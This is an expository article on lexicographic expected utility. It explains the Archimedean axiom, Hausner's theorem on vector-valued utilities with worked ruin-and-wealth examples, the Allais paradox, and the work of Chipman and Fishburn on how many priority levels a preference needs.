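# Expected utility without the Archimedean axiom: lexicographic utilities and lexicographic probabilities

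## Expected utility and the axiom that rules out strict priorities

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk. It assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible outcome and ranks risky options by their average utility, weighted by probability. In this theory, every good can be traded off against every other. If a second dollar adds anything to a person's utility, the person should accept some chance of financial ruin, perhaps one in a billion, to get it. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, trace this idea of universal substitutability back at least to the economist Francis Edgeworth.

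Expected utility theory rules out strict priorities through a single assumption, the Archimedean axiom, which many authors call continuity. Someone who would not accept any chance of ruin, however small, to gain a dollar violates this axiom but may satisfy all the others. Such a person puts avoiding ruin first and considers money only when choosing between equally safe options. Rankings of this kind are called lexicographic because they work like dictionary order, which sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties.

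The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that people should value a gamble by its expected utility rather than its expected payoff in money. He assumed both the averaging and the utilities, which he took to measure the satisfaction that a sum of money brings. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), von Neumann and Morgenstern derived both the numerical utilities and the averaging from a few conditions on preferences between risky options. The axioms below follow later and tidier versions of theirs, mainly the one in Fishburn's *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988).

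### Lotteries and the four axioms

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. A certain outcome is a lottery that assigns it probability 1. The mixture a·p + (1 − a)·q of two lotteries p and q yields p with probability a and q with probability 1 − a, and is itself a lottery. For example, suppose that p pays two dollars for certain and that q brings either ruin or one dollar, with equal probability. The mixture with a = 1/2 then pays two dollars with probability 1/2, pays one dollar with probability 1/4, and brings ruin with probability 1/4.

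The only other ingredient is the preference of an agent, meaning whoever does the choosing. Write p ≻ q if the agent prefers p to q, and p ~ q if the agent is indifferent, preferring neither to the other. The four axioms are these:

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: an agent who likes p at least as much as q, and q at least as much as r, likes p at least as much as r.
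3. Independence: if p ≻ q, then a·p + (1 − a)·r ≻ a·q + (1 − a)·r for every third lottery r and every a above 0 and up to 1. The same holds with indifference in place of preference.
4. The Archimedean axiom: if p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and some other mixture of p and r is worse than q. Both mixtures give p and r some weight.

The usual defence of independence treats each mixture as a two-stage lottery, starting with the toss of a coin that lands heads with probability a. On tails, both mixtures yield r. On heads, one yields p and the other q, so the agent's preference between p and q should determine its preference between the mixtures.

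The third axiom's clause on indifference is nearly redundant in the standard theory, where Fishburn assumes independence only for strict preference and derives the rest. But his derivation uses the Archimedean axiom, and without that axiom the clause can fail. For example, an agent might rank lotteries over three prizes A, B and C first by the chance of C, preferring a higher chance. Between lotteries with an equal, positive chance of C, it prefers the one with the higher chance of A, but it is indifferent between lotteries with no chance of C. This agent never violates independence for strict preference, yet it is indifferent between A and B while preferring an even chance of A or C to an even chance of B or C. Anyone who drops the Archimedean axiom therefore has to assume independence for indifference as well as strict preference, as Blume and colleagues do.

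Von Neumann and Morgenstern justified the fourth axiom by remarking that the influence of anything, however desirable, can be made as weak as one likes by giving it a small enough chance. They called this a plausible "continuity" assumption and assumed the same of undesirable things. If p is better than q and q is better than r, then adding a small enough chance of something wonderful to r should not make it better than q, and adding a small enough chance of something terrible to p should not make it worse than q.

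Many textbooks state the axiom differently: if p ≻ q ≻ r, there is a weight c at which the agent is indifferent between q and the mixture c·p + (1 − c)·r. Given the first three axioms, the two forms are equivalent. By independence, a mixture of p and r gets better as the weight on p rises. So if the indifferent mixture exists, a slightly larger weight on p gives a mixture better than q and a slightly smaller weight gives one worse than q, which is the form in the list above. For the converse, as the weight on p rises from 0 to 1, the mixtures start out worse than q and end up better, so some weight c divides the two ranges. If the mixture at c were better than q, then by the strict form one could add a little more r and still have a mixture better than q, so a weight below c would suffice and c would not be the dividing point. The same argument in reverse shows that the mixture at c is not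 worse than q, so the agent is indifferent between the two.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a real-valued function u on lotteries such that p ≻ q exactly when u(p) > u(q), and u is linear: u(a·p + (1 − a)·q) = a·u(p) + (1 − a)·u(q). Any lottery over finitely many outcomes can be built by repeatedly mixing sure outcomes, so linearity implies that u(p) is the average of u(x) over all outcomes x, weighted by p's probability of x.

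The function is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. If u represents the preferences, then so does a·u + b for any positive number a and any number b, and no other linear function does. As with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, it makes sense to compare the gap between two outcomes with the gap between two others, but not to call one outcome twice as good as another.

An example from von Neumann and Morgenstern shows how preferences determine utilities. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk is offered a choice between a cup of coffee and a glass that will hold tea or milk, depending on a chance device. If tea has utility 1 and milk has utility 0, the utility of coffee is the probability of tea at which the person is indifferent between the cup and the glass. If that probability is 0.7, coffee has utility 0.7. The proof of the theorem assigns utilities to all lotteries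 in the same way, using two fixed lotteries as the ends of a scale and extending the scale to lotteries better or worse than both. Each step requires a mixture of two lotteries that is indifferent to a third, and the Archimedean axiom guarantees that one exists.

### Ruin, one dollar, two dollars

Suppose an agent chooses between lotteries over three outcomes: ruin, one dollar and two dollars. The agent always prefers the lottery with the smaller chance of ruin. If the chances are equal, the agent prefers the lottery with more expected dollars, counting ruin as zero dollars. Counting ruin as any other amount would give the same ranking, because expected dollars matter only when the chances of ruin are equal. Blume and colleagues give a more general version of this example, which they take from the economist John Chipman's work on portfolio choice.

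The agent prefers one dollar for certain to a lottery with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin and two dollars otherwise, although the lottery pays 1.998 dollars on average. If two lotteries both carry a 10 percent chance of ruin, the agent prefers the one that otherwise pays two dollars to the one that otherwise pays one.

These preferences are complete and transitive because the agent compares only numbers. They also satisfy independence. Mixing p and q with the same r, each with positive weight a, multiplies the differences in their chances of ruin and in their expected dollars by a. This doesn't change whether either difference is positive, negative or zero, so the agent ranks the mixtures as it ranks p and q.

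These preferences violate the Archimedean axiom. The agent prefers two dollars to one dollar and one dollar to ruin, so the axiom requires that some mixture with positive probability on both two dollars and ruin be better than one dollar for certain. But every such mixture carries some chance of ruin, so the agent prefers the sure dollar. No mixture is exactly as good as one dollar either, since the mixture is worse whenever the probability of two dollars is below 1 and better when it equals 1. A counterexample needs at least three outcomes, because with only two, independence already forces the agent to rank lotteries by their chance of the better outcome, and that ranking satisfies the Archimedean axiom.

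Let one dollar have utility 0 and two dollars utility 1. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a sure dollar and a gamble that yields two dollars with probability c and ruin with probability 1 − c. Linearity then requires 0 = c·1 + (1 − c)·u(ruin), so u(ruin) = −c/(1 − c). An agent who would accept a risk of ruin of up to 1 in 1,000 gives ruin a utility of −999. If the limit is one in a million, the utility is −999,999. An agent who would accept no risk at all needs a utility for ruin that is below −c/(1 − c) for every c < 1, and no real number is that low. Setting the utility to minus infinity also fails, because every lottery with any chance of ruin would then have an expected utility of minus infinity. The agent would be indifferent between a 1 percent and a 99 percent chance of ruin, when in fact it cares about that difference more than about anything else.

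### The lexicographic order

A single number per lottery cannot represent the agent's preferences, but the pair (minus the lottery's chance of ruin, expected dollars) can. The sure dollar becomes (0, 1), and two dollars with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruin becomes (−0.001, 1.998). The agent compares the first entries and, because 0 exceeds −0.001, chooses the sure dollar without comparing the second entries.

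A vector (x₁, …, x_K) ranks above a vector (y₁, …, y_K) in the lexicographic order if xᵢ > yᵢ at the first position i where they differ. Each position is a level, and the first level has the highest priority. No advantage on a lower level, however large, makes up for a disadvantage on a higher one. Melvin Hausner proved that every ranking that satisfies the first three axioms can be represented this way, with a vector of expected utilities in place of a single one.

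A ranking of finitely many sure outcomes can always be represented by numbers, even if it involves strict priorities. Ruin, one dollar and two dollars can have the utilities 0, 1 and 2, or any other increasing numbers. A ranking with two levels is also easy to number when there are few options. Suppose that each option has a safety score and a comfort score, both whole numbers from 0 to 9, and that safety has strict priority. The number 10 × safety + comfort then puts all hundred combinations in the right order.

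That number no longer represents a strict priority for safety when the options include lotteries. An option with safety 5 and comfort 0 gets 50. An option with comfort 1 and safety 5, except for a 1 in 20 chance that safety drops to 4, gets 50.5 on average. The second option ranks higher, but an agent with a strict priority for safety would choose the first. Raising the weight of 10 on safety to a million leaves the same problem at smaller probabilities. A real-valued utility can reproduce a strict priority among finitely many sure outcomes, but no single expected utility reproduces it over all the lotteries on them.

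With a continuum of options, even a nonlinear utility function may not exist. No real-valued function, for example, represents the lexicographic order of the plane. The classic proof supposes that such a function U exists. For every real number x, the point (x, 1) ranks above (x, 0), so U(x, 1) is greater than U(x, 0), and we can choose a rational number between them. If x is less than z, then (x, 1) ranks below (z, 0), so the rational number chosen for x is less than the one chosen for z. Each real number therefore gets a different rational number. But the rational numbers are countable, meaning that they can be arranged in a single infinite list, and the real numbers are not, so U cannot exist.

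The same argument applies to the three-outcome example. For each chance of ruin t below 1, expected dollars can take any value from 1 − t (if the agent gets one dollar whenever ruin does not occur) to 2(1 − t). A real-valued function that ranked these lotteries correctly would need a separate interval of values for each t, and there are more such intervals than rational numbers. If the agent faced only lotteries with rational probabilities, the set of lotteries would be countable and some real-valued function would rank them correctly. That function still could not be an expected utility, because the calculation with u(ruin) also works when c is rational.

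### The standing of the axiom

Theorists have been less attached to the Archimedean axiom than to the other three. Fishburn calls it "a concession to our system of real numbers" more than to any intuitive idea of rationality, though he grants it some common sense. Blume and colleagues report the view that economists assume it more for mathematical convenience than because it describes behaviour. They also mention its "existential nature". The axiom requires only that some suitable mixture exists, and doesn't specify which one, so no finite record of choices can refute it. Someone who turns down a one in a million chance of ruin may have a strict priority, or may be willing to accept a chance of one in a billion. Whether rationality requires the axiom is a separate dispute that depends on arguments about exploitable patterns of choice.

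Blume and colleagues point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of the theory, mentioned lexicographic utility on page 631 of their book. Readers sometimes look for it in the first chapter, which has a remark about a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility". That remark is about people who violate the completeness axiom because they cannot always say which of two options they prefer, whereas an agent with strict priorities can always rank the options.

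## Vector utilities: Hausner's theorem

Hausner's theorem, published in 1954, shows that an agent who violates only the Archimedean axiom must have strict priorities. With finitely many outcomes, the theorem also limits the number of priority levels.

### The theorem for finitely many outcomes

Suppose there are n possible outcomes, where n is at least 2. In the version that Blume and colleagues give, an agent's preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if there are linear functions u₁, …, u_K on the lotteries such that

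p ≻ q exactly when (u₁(p), …, u_K(p)) ranks above (u₁(q), …, u_K(q)) in the lexicographic order.

The agent never needs more than n − 1 levels. Each level is an ordinary expected utility.

There is always at least one level, because even an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries has a constant u₁. If one level is enough, the result reduces to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) note in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that this is the case in which the agent also satisfies continuity.

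With two outcomes the bound is one level, which agrees with the earlier finding that a violation of the Archimedean axiom requires at least three outcomes. Some agents need all n − 1 levels. Suppose the outcomes are death, injury, a bruise and no harm, and the agent first minimises the chance of death, then the chance of injury, then the chance of a bruise. This agent needs three levels. A fourth would be redundant because the four probabilities add up to 1, so two lotteries that agree on three of them are the same lottery.

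With infinitely many outcomes the agent may need infinitely many levels, a case that Pedersen and Alexander treat in a very general form in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025). McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas showed in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) that a strong form of independence is necessary and sufficient for a vector-valued expected utility, even when the agent cannot compare every pair of lotteries. The vectors then need not be completely ranked either, and adding completeness puts them in a lexicographic order.

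The easy half of Hausner's theorem is that preferences represented by vectors of expected utilities satisfy the three axioms, for the same reasons as in the example with ruin, one dollar and two dollars. The harder half is that any preferences satisfying the axioms can be represented by such vectors.

### The proof by repeated separation

Hausner's construction uses linear algebra. Blume and colleagues sketch a more geometric proof, which they take from Fishburn and which the game theorist Roger Myerson also used. Each lottery is a list of n probabilities. The entries of the difference p − q between two lotteries add up to zero, so any n − 1 of them determine the last one. The differences therefore lie in a space of n − 1 dimensions, which gives the bound on the number of levels.

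A difference p − q is preferred if p ≻ q. By independence, this does not depend on which two lotteries produce the difference. Suppose that p − q = p′ − q′ and that p ≻ q. Then ½p + ½q′ and ½q + ½p′ are the same lottery. If the agent did not prefer p′ to q′, independence would make ½p + ½q′ better than ½q + ½q′, and ½q + ½q′ at least as good as ½q + ½p′. The agent would then prefer a lottery to itself. Shakerinava and colleagues describe independence as a cancellation law because the agent can cancel whatever two lotteries have in common and compare what is left.

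Now let H be the set of all sums of preferred differences, each multiplied by some positive number. H is a convex cone, meaning that the sum of any two members, or any positive multiple of one, is also in H. The proof requires that H not contain the zero vector. Blume and colleagues treat this as clear without arguing for it, but it depends on independence. Suppose two preferred differences p − q and p′ − q′ add up to zero. Then ½p + ½p′ and ½q + ½q′ are the same lottery. Independence gives ½p + ½p′ ≻ ½q + ½p′, because p ≻ q, and ½q + ½p′ ≻ ½q + ½q′, because p′ ≻ q′. By transitivity the agent prefers a lottery to itself, which is impossible. The same argument covers longer sums and unequal weights.

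The rest of the construction goes in rounds.

1. A hyperplane is a flat slice with one dimension less than the space around it, such as a line in a plane. By a standard theorem of geometry, a convex cone that does not contain zero lies on one side of some hyperplane through zero, though it may touch it. In symbols, there is a list of weights v₁ such that v₁·d ≥ 0 for every d in H, with v₁·d > 0 for at least one.
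2. Read the weights in v₁ as the utilities of the outcomes. Then v₁·(p − q) is u₁(p) − u₁(q), so u₁ never puts a lottery below one that the agent likes less. This is level one.
3. Keep only the members of H that lie in the hyperplane, where v₁·d = 0. These are the preferences that level one cannot explain. They again form a convex cone without zero, in a space of lower dimension.
4. Find a hyperplane for this smaller cone, which gives level two, and repeat until no preferred differences are left. Every round removes at least one dimension, so there are at most n − 1 rounds.

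Every preferred difference now has a positive entry at the first level where its entry isn't zero, as the lexicographic order requires. Indifferent lotteries must also get equal vectors, and the proof of this uses independence for indifference. Let e be the difference between two indifferent lotteries and d a preferred difference. Then d + t·e is in H for every real number t, so v₁·(d + t·e) is always at least zero, which is possible only if v₁·e = 0. The same argument applies at each level in turn. Since preferences are complete, any two lotteries are either indifferent or strictly ranked, so the vectors reproduce the agent's preferences exactly.

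The construction can be drawn for the earlier example with ruin, one dollar and two dollars. Let x be the change in the chance of ruin and y the change in the chance of two dollars. The agent prefers a change if x < 0, or if x = 0 and y > 0. On a plane with x running to the right and y upwards, H is everything to the left of the vertical axis together with the upper half of the axis. The vertical axis is the only line through zero that has all of H on one side, counting the line itself, so level one is minus the chance of ruin. Level one doesn't rank changes along the axis, so a second round is needed, and it gives the chance of two dollars as level two. Between lotteries with the same chance of ruin, a higher chance of two dollars means more expected dollars, so this is the same ranking as before.

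Another agent would accept a chance of ruin of up to 1 in 1,000 to get two dollars instead of one. With utilities of −999, 0 and 1, this agent prefers every change with y > 999x. Its cone is a half-plane without the boundary line, and the agent is indifferent to the changes on that line, so the construction stops after one round. The Archimedean axiom always has this effect, because it guarantees that a preferred difference stays preferred after a slight shift in any direction, and a cone with that property contains no point of the hyperplane that bounds it.

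Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) gives another direct derivation. It groups preference intervals, which are pairs of lotteries where the agent prefers one to the other, into equivalence classes and shows that these classes account for the hierarchy of levels. The ruin example has two kinds of interval, those whose lotteries differ in the chance of ruin and those whose lotteries differ only in expected dollars.

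### Ruin first, then wealth

Chipman's version of the ruin example allows any finite number of wealth levels. Level one gives ruin a utility of 0 and every other outcome a utility of 1, so the expected utility of a lottery on level one is its chance of avoiding ruin. Level two is expected wealth. Here are three lotteries, with ruin counted as zero dollars on level two:

| Lottery | Level one: chance of avoiding ruin | Level two: expected wealth |
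|---|---|---|
| X: 1% ruin, otherwise $100 | 0.990 | 99 |
| Y: 0.9% ruin, otherwise $1 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Z: 1% ruin, 50% $300, 49% $0 | 0.990 | 150 |

The agent prefers Y to both X and Z on level one alone. Choosing Y reduces the chance of ruin by one in a thousand, and for this the agent gives up about 98 dollars of expected wealth relative to X and about 149 relative to Z. It would give up a million dollars for the same reduction. X and Z tie on level one, so the agent compares them on level two, where it prefers Z because 150 is greater than 99. The agent therefore ranks Y first, Z second and X last.

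The agent compares X and Z at level two only because their chances of ruin are exactly equal. If Z had a 1.0001 percent chance of ruin, the agent would choose X, and no increase in the 300-dollar prize would change that.

### How much the numbers mean

In ordinary expected utility theory, one can change the zero and the unit of the utility scale and nothing else. With several levels there is more freedom. Each level has its own zero and its own unit, and one may also add any multiple of a higher level to a lower one. For two levels, the new utilities are

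u₁′ = a·u₁ + b

u₂′ = c·u₂ + m·u₁ + d

where a and c are positive and b, d and m are any numbers, including negative ones. Shakerinava and colleagues write the general rule as u′ = A·u + b, where A is a lower triangular matrix with positive numbers on the diagonal. A matrix is a square grid of multipliers, and "lower triangular" means that every entry above the diagonal is zero, so no lower level ever feeds into a higher one. The rule assumes that no level is idle. One could always insert a constant level somewhere in the middle, and that would shift the numbering of the levels without changing a preference.

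The geometric proof shows why these are the only changes allowed. If a difference d has v₁·d > 0, the agent cannot be indifferent to it or prefer its opposite, so by completeness d must be a preferred difference. The cone H therefore contains everything on one side of the first hyperplane. Only one hyperplane bounds that region, which determines u₁ up to its zero and unit. Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, reaches a related result without lotteries. He studies all real-valued utilities that never rank a preferred option lower, and for lexicographic preferences, requiring continuity leaves only one function and its multiples. Level two has to rank correctly only inside the first hyperplane, where level one is tied. Outside it, level two can take any values that keep it linear, and adding a multiple of u₁ changes only these values.

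In the ruin example, the third column below gives level two plus 5,000 times level one, and the fourth gives level two plus 200,000 times level one.

| Lottery | Level one | Level two | Level two + 5,000 × level one | Level two + 200,000 × level one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.990 | 99 | 5,049 | 198,099 |
| Y | 0.991 | 0.991 | 4,955.991 | 198,200.991 |
| Z | 0.990 | 150 | 5,100 | 198,150 |

The agent still chooses Y over the other two on level one. Z still beats X on level two by 51 points in every column, because X and Z have the same level-one value and so gain the same amount. The level-two difference between X and Y changes from column to column. X is ahead by about 98 points, then by about 93, and in the last column it is behind by about 102. None of the agent's choices depend on this difference, so its preferences don't determine the size of the difference or even its sign.

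It is therefore meaningless to say that ruin is as bad on level two as losing 5,000 dollars. Changing ruin's level-two value from zero to −5,000 dollars is the same as adding 5,000 times level one to level two and then subtracting 5,000 from every level-two value, which changes no choice. Blume and colleagues use −1, which works equally well. It is also meaningless to say that safety matters a thousand times as much as money to this agent, because the two levels have separate units and there is no ratio between them.

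Gaps between lotteries that tie on all higher levels can still be meaningfully compared. The step from 100 to 300 dollars is worth twice the step from nothing to 100 dollars on any permitted scale. Gaps on level one are always comparable, so cutting the chance of ruin from 3 to 1 percent is worth twice as much as cutting it from 2 to 1 percent.

Mixing level two into level one does change choices. If one hundred-thousandth of level two is added to level one, Z gets 0.9915 and Y gets about 0.9910, so the agent would choose Z despite its higher chance of ruin. The matrix has zeros above the diagonal because any positive number there would let the agent trade off its first priority against lower ones.

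### Aspiration levels

Chipman also considered people who want above all to reach a certain amount of wealth. Level one is the chance of reaching it, and level two is an ordinary expected utility. He offered this as an explanation of why the same person buys both insurance, which removes a risk, and lottery tickets, which add one. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage had already explained this behaviour within expected utility theory, using a utility curve that bends downwards at some amounts of wealth and upwards at others.

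Suppose that someone has 50,000 dollars in wealth, including a 30,000-dollar house, and aspires to a million. A one-dollar ticket offers a 1 in 5 million chance of winning a million dollars, so it is worth 20 cents on average. Without the ticket the person has no chance of reaching a million, so buying it is better at level one and the person buys it. The house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down, and insurance costs 40 dollars, which is 10 more than the expected loss. Insurance does not affect the chance of reaching a million, so the choice depends on level two. If level two is the expected logarithm of wealth, the premium lowers it by about 0.00080 and going uninsured would lower it by about 0.00092, so the person insures the house.

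But this explanation works only if the person can't buy more tickets. The 40-dollar premium would also pay for 40 more tickets, which would raise the chance of reaching a million. Because level one takes priority, that increase outweighs any protection for the house. The person should therefore sell everything and buy 50,000 tickets for a 1 percent chance of success. People who buy both insurance and lottery tickets usually buy only a few tickets. Friedman and Savage's curve can accommodate that, because it assigns a finite value to reaching the higher level of wealth.

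More generally, according to Blume and colleagues, one can use a lexicographic representation for any preference that depends on whether some constraint is met, such as staying solvent or reaching a target.

### Does it explain the Allais paradox?

In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that became the best-known challenge to expected utility theory. In a common version, the first choice is between A, a million dollars for certain, and B, a 10 percent chance of five million, an 89 percent chance of one million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. The second choice is between C, an 11 percent chance of a million, and D, a 10 percent chance of five million. C and D both pay nothing otherwise. Many people choose A over B and D over C.

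Blume and colleagues list resolutions of the Allais paradox among the areas where non-Archimedean choice theory has been useful. But Hausner's agent cannot choose both A over B and D over C, even if she gives absolute priority to avoiding the 1 percent chance of nothing. Moving from B to A lowers the chance of five million by 10 points, raises the chance of one million by 11 points and lowers the chance of nothing by 1 point. Moving from D to C makes the same changes. By independence, preference depends only on the difference between two lotteries, so anyone who prefers A to B must prefer C to D. This argument doesn't use the Archimedean axiom, so dropping the axiom doesn't make the two choices compatible.

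An agent who first minimises the chance of getting nothing chooses A and C, the latter because the chance of getting nothing is 89 percent under C and 90 percent under D. An agent who first maximises the chance of five million chooses B and D. Daniel Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* makes the same distinction between theories meant to describe how people choose, which reject independence, and theories based on lexicographic orderings, which keep independence and reject only continuity.

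The resolution that Blume and colleagues describe, from Gilboa's *A Combination of Expected Utility and Maxmin Decision Criteria* (1988), changes both axioms. The paper axiomatises a rule that ranks lotteries by an increasing function of their expected utility and their minimum utility, which is the utility of the worst outcome that has positive probability. It also axiomatises a lexicographic version, which ranks lotteries by minimum utility and breaks ties by a combination of minimum and expected utility.

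If nothing has a utility of 0, one million a utility of 1 and five million a utility of 1.5, the expected utility of A is 1 and that of B is 1.04, so someone who maximises expected utility would choose B over A and D over C. A rule of Gilboa's type might score each lottery at 0.8 times its expected utility plus 0.2 times its minimum utility. A then scores 1, and B scores 0.832 because its minimum is 0. C scores 0.088 and D scores 0.12. The rule therefore selects A and D, as many people do. The lexicographic version also selects A and D, because A has a better worst outcome than B, while C and D have the same worst outcome and D is better on the second level.

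Independence fails here because the minimum ignores probabilities. A has a better worst outcome than B. Both offer an 89 percent chance of a million, and replacing it with an 89 percent chance of nothing turns them into C and D, whose worst outcome is winning nothing. A's advantage therefore disappears, whereas in Hausner's theory mixing can shrink an advantage but never remove it. Gilboa's rule still satisfies independence between two lotteries with the same worst outcome, because mixing both with a third lottery leaves their worst outcomes equal and expected utility decides.

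The scoring rule also violates the Archimedean axiom, although it has no levels. A lottery between five million dollars and nothing scores at most 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, however small the chance of nothing. If four million has a utility of 1.4, no such lottery is as good as a sure four million. Jean-Yves Jaffray built a similar model in *Choice under risk and the security factor* (1988). He also weakened both independence and continuity, and preferences in his model depend on a decision's security level and its expected utility.

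Experiments give these models mixed support. Schmidt and Zank (2013) review the evidence in *Chance Theory* and report that Allais's effects depend on the presence of a safe option, and that violations of expected utility theory become much rarer when experimenters move that option slightly away from certainty. Gilboa's rule predicts this kind of change, because once A carries a tiny chance of nothing, its worst outcome is no better than B's, and expected utility decides. But the rule gives the same weight to a one in a billion chance of nothing as to an even chance, because both produce the same minimum. Schmidt and Zimper, in *Security and potential level preferences with thresholds*, find that the models of Gilboa and Jaffray fit the classical Allais choices but systematically fail in experiments with low probabilities of bad or good outcomes. Their own model fixes this by adding thresholds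 to how people perceive the worst and best outcomes.

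## How many levels are needed: Chipman and Fishburn

Hausner's bound of n − 1 levels applies only to lotteries over a finite number n of outcomes. Chipman studied preferences over arbitrary sets, whose elements need not be lotteries, and Fishburn found conditions that keep the number of levels finite when there are infinitely many outcomes.

### Chipman: every ranking has a vector utility

In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no real-valued function represents the lexicographic order of the plane. According to Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, this result prompted Chipman to look for a kind of utility that could represent every ranking. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, allowed any set of alternatives and assumed only that the agent's ranking of them is complete and transitive. He proved that one can always give each alternative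 a list of real numbers so that the lexicographic order of the lists matches the ranking. The lists may have to be transfinite, which means that they have positions after all the finite ones.

Mandler's short proof gives each alternative a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for every alternative z. The entry for z in x's list is 1 if x is at least as good as z and 0 if not. If the agent prefers x to y, the entry for z = x is 1 in x's list and 0 in y's. No entry is 1 for y and 0 for x, because whenever y is at least as good as z, so is x. So x has the 1 at the first entry where the lists differ. If the agent is indifferent between x and y, their lists are identical.

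The proof relies on there being a first entry where the lists differ, so the entries must be well-ordered, meaning that every non-empty set of positions has a first member. The well-ordering theorem of set theory guarantees that any set can be well-ordered, but the theorem's proof gives no method for finding such an order.

Chipman concluded that utility is by nature a vector. *Continuous Multi-utility Representations of Preorders and the Chipman Approach* (2024) reports that he thought vectors were easier to understand than single numbers and preferable even where a single number would be enough. A real-valued utility exists only if some countable set of alternatives is spread densely enough through the ranking, and Chipman saw no economic intuition behind countability. A single number is enough if preferences also satisfy a topological condition that he called the Axiom of Substitution.

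His theorem gives this view less support than it might seem to, because it covers every ranking, including those without any priorities. For someone who simply wants more money, Mandler's method uses a countable list of yes-or-no levels, one for each rational number r, which record whether a sum is at least r dollars. The levels work equally well in any order, so putting the level for 5 dollars before the level for 7 doesn't mean that the person cares more about reaching 5 dollars than 7.

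Mandler uses the length of such lists to measure how concisely one can describe a ranking. With eight ranks, three yes-or-no levels are enough: whether the option is in the top half, whether it is in the top half of its half, and whether it is in the top half of its quarter. Comparing every pair of ranks would take 28 judgments. The lexicographic order of the plane has no real-valued utility, but two real-valued levels are enough to describe it. The general proof would give it one level for every point of the plane.

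Chipman's levels also need not be linear in probability, so they are not expected utilities in general. Consider again the agent who first minimises the chance of ruin and then maximises expected dollars, and let z be one dollar for certain. The level for z gives two dollars the value 1 and ruin the value 0. If it were linear, it would give an even chance of each the value ½, but it gives 0 because the agent prefers the sure dollar. Hausner's levels are expected utilities because he assumed independence, which also means that the agent's preferences determine the number of levels.

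### Levels as classes of preferences

Suppose that an agent prefers p to q and also prefers r to s. To find out whether the first preference has absolute priority over the second, offer the agent a choice between two mixtures:

ε·p + (1 − ε)·s

ε·q + (1 − ε)·r

The first mixture has the better lottery on the part with weight ε, and the second has the better lottery on the rest. If the agent chooses the first mixture for every positive ε, then even a tiny chance of getting p instead of q outweighs a near-certainty of getting r instead of s. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) define priority between preferences this way in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*. The agent weighs (1 − ε)/ε repetitions of the preference for r over s against one instance of the preference for p over q. Two preferences belong to the same class if enough repetitions of either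 outweigh the other.

For the ruin agent, let the first preference be for one dollar over ruin and the second for two dollars over one. The first mixture is then a sure dollar, and the second yields ruin with probability ε and two dollars otherwise. The agent takes the sure dollar for every ε, so the two preferences belong to different classes. An agent that would accept a chance of ruin of up to 1 in 1,000 takes the gamble when ε = 1/2,000, so 1,999 repetitions of the one-dollar gain outweigh one escape from ruin. It takes the sure dollar when ε = 1/2. Its choice depends on ε, so its two preferences belong to the same class.

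If preferences are complete and satisfy independence, the classes are totally ordered by priority. McCarthy and colleagues prove that in any representation by linear levels with no redundant level, the levels match the classes one to one and in the same order. All such representations of an agent's preferences therefore have the same number of levels.

Fishburn used preference intervals to derive the hierarchy in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, builds on Fishburn's later work and shows how to assign values to lotteries in the interval from a lottery x down to a less preferred lottery y. The value of any z ranked between them is the weight on x above which mixtures of x and y are better than z and below which they are worse, so x gets 1 and y gets 0. Without the Archimedean axiom, the mixture at exactly that weight may be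 better or worse than z.

The scale is linear and never gives a less preferred lottery a higher value, but it can give two lotteries the same value when the agent prefers one of them. On the ruin agent's interval from two dollars down to ruin, for example, any chance of ruin makes a mixture worse than the sure dollar, so the dividing weight for one dollar is 1. One dollar and two dollars then have the same value, and the scale measures the chance of avoiding ruin. The interval from two dollars down to one has length zero on this scale, so it belongs to a lower class. The scale for that interval measures the chance of two dollars.

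Fishburn needed all but one of Hausner's axioms to sort the intervals into classes and so obtain the hierarchy. The last axiom makes the levels linear. It appears to be independence for indifference, which Nakamura lists separately from independence for strict preference. The earlier example with prizes A, B and C has a hierarchy of two classes, but its second level is not an expected utility. The agent ranks lotteries by the chance of C and then, only if there is some chance of C, by the chance of A. Its second level is the chance of A when C is possible and 0 when it isn't. Prizes A and C both have the value 0 on that level, so an expected utility would also give an even chance of either the value 0, but its value is ½.

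### An agent with infinitely many levels

Suppose the possible outcomes are 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. An agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of outcome 1. If those chances are equal, it compares the chances of outcome 2 in the same way, then of outcome 3, and so on.

Any two different lotteries give some outcome different chances, and there is a first such outcome, so the agent can compare them. The ranking is transitive for the same reason as dictionary order, and it satisfies independence for the same reason as the ruin agent's ranking.

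No finite number of linear levels represents these preferences. Suppose K levels were enough, and consider only lotteries over the first K + 2 outcomes. The difference between two such lotteries is a list of K + 2 numbers that add to zero, so one can choose K + 1 of them freely. A tie on all K levels imposes K linear equations on these numbers. Since there are more unknowns than equations, there is a nonzero solution. Adding a small multiple of that solution to the lottery that gives all K + 2 outcomes the same chance produces a different lottery with the same value on every level. The K levels would therefore make the agent indifferent between these two lotteries, but this agent is never indifferent between different lotteries.

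Infinitely many levels work if level k is the probability of outcome k. Each comparison still ends after finitely many steps, although no fixed number is enough for every pair of lotteries.

Other hierarchies have no highest level. Suppose that the outcomes are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and that any chance of a higher-numbered outcome outweighs everything below it. Then the level for outcome 11 takes priority over the level for outcome 10, and so on upwards without end. To compare two lotteries, the agent looks at the highest-numbered outcome whose chance differs between them. Two different lotteries always have such an outcome if each has only finitely many possible outcomes, but they may not if they have infinitely many.

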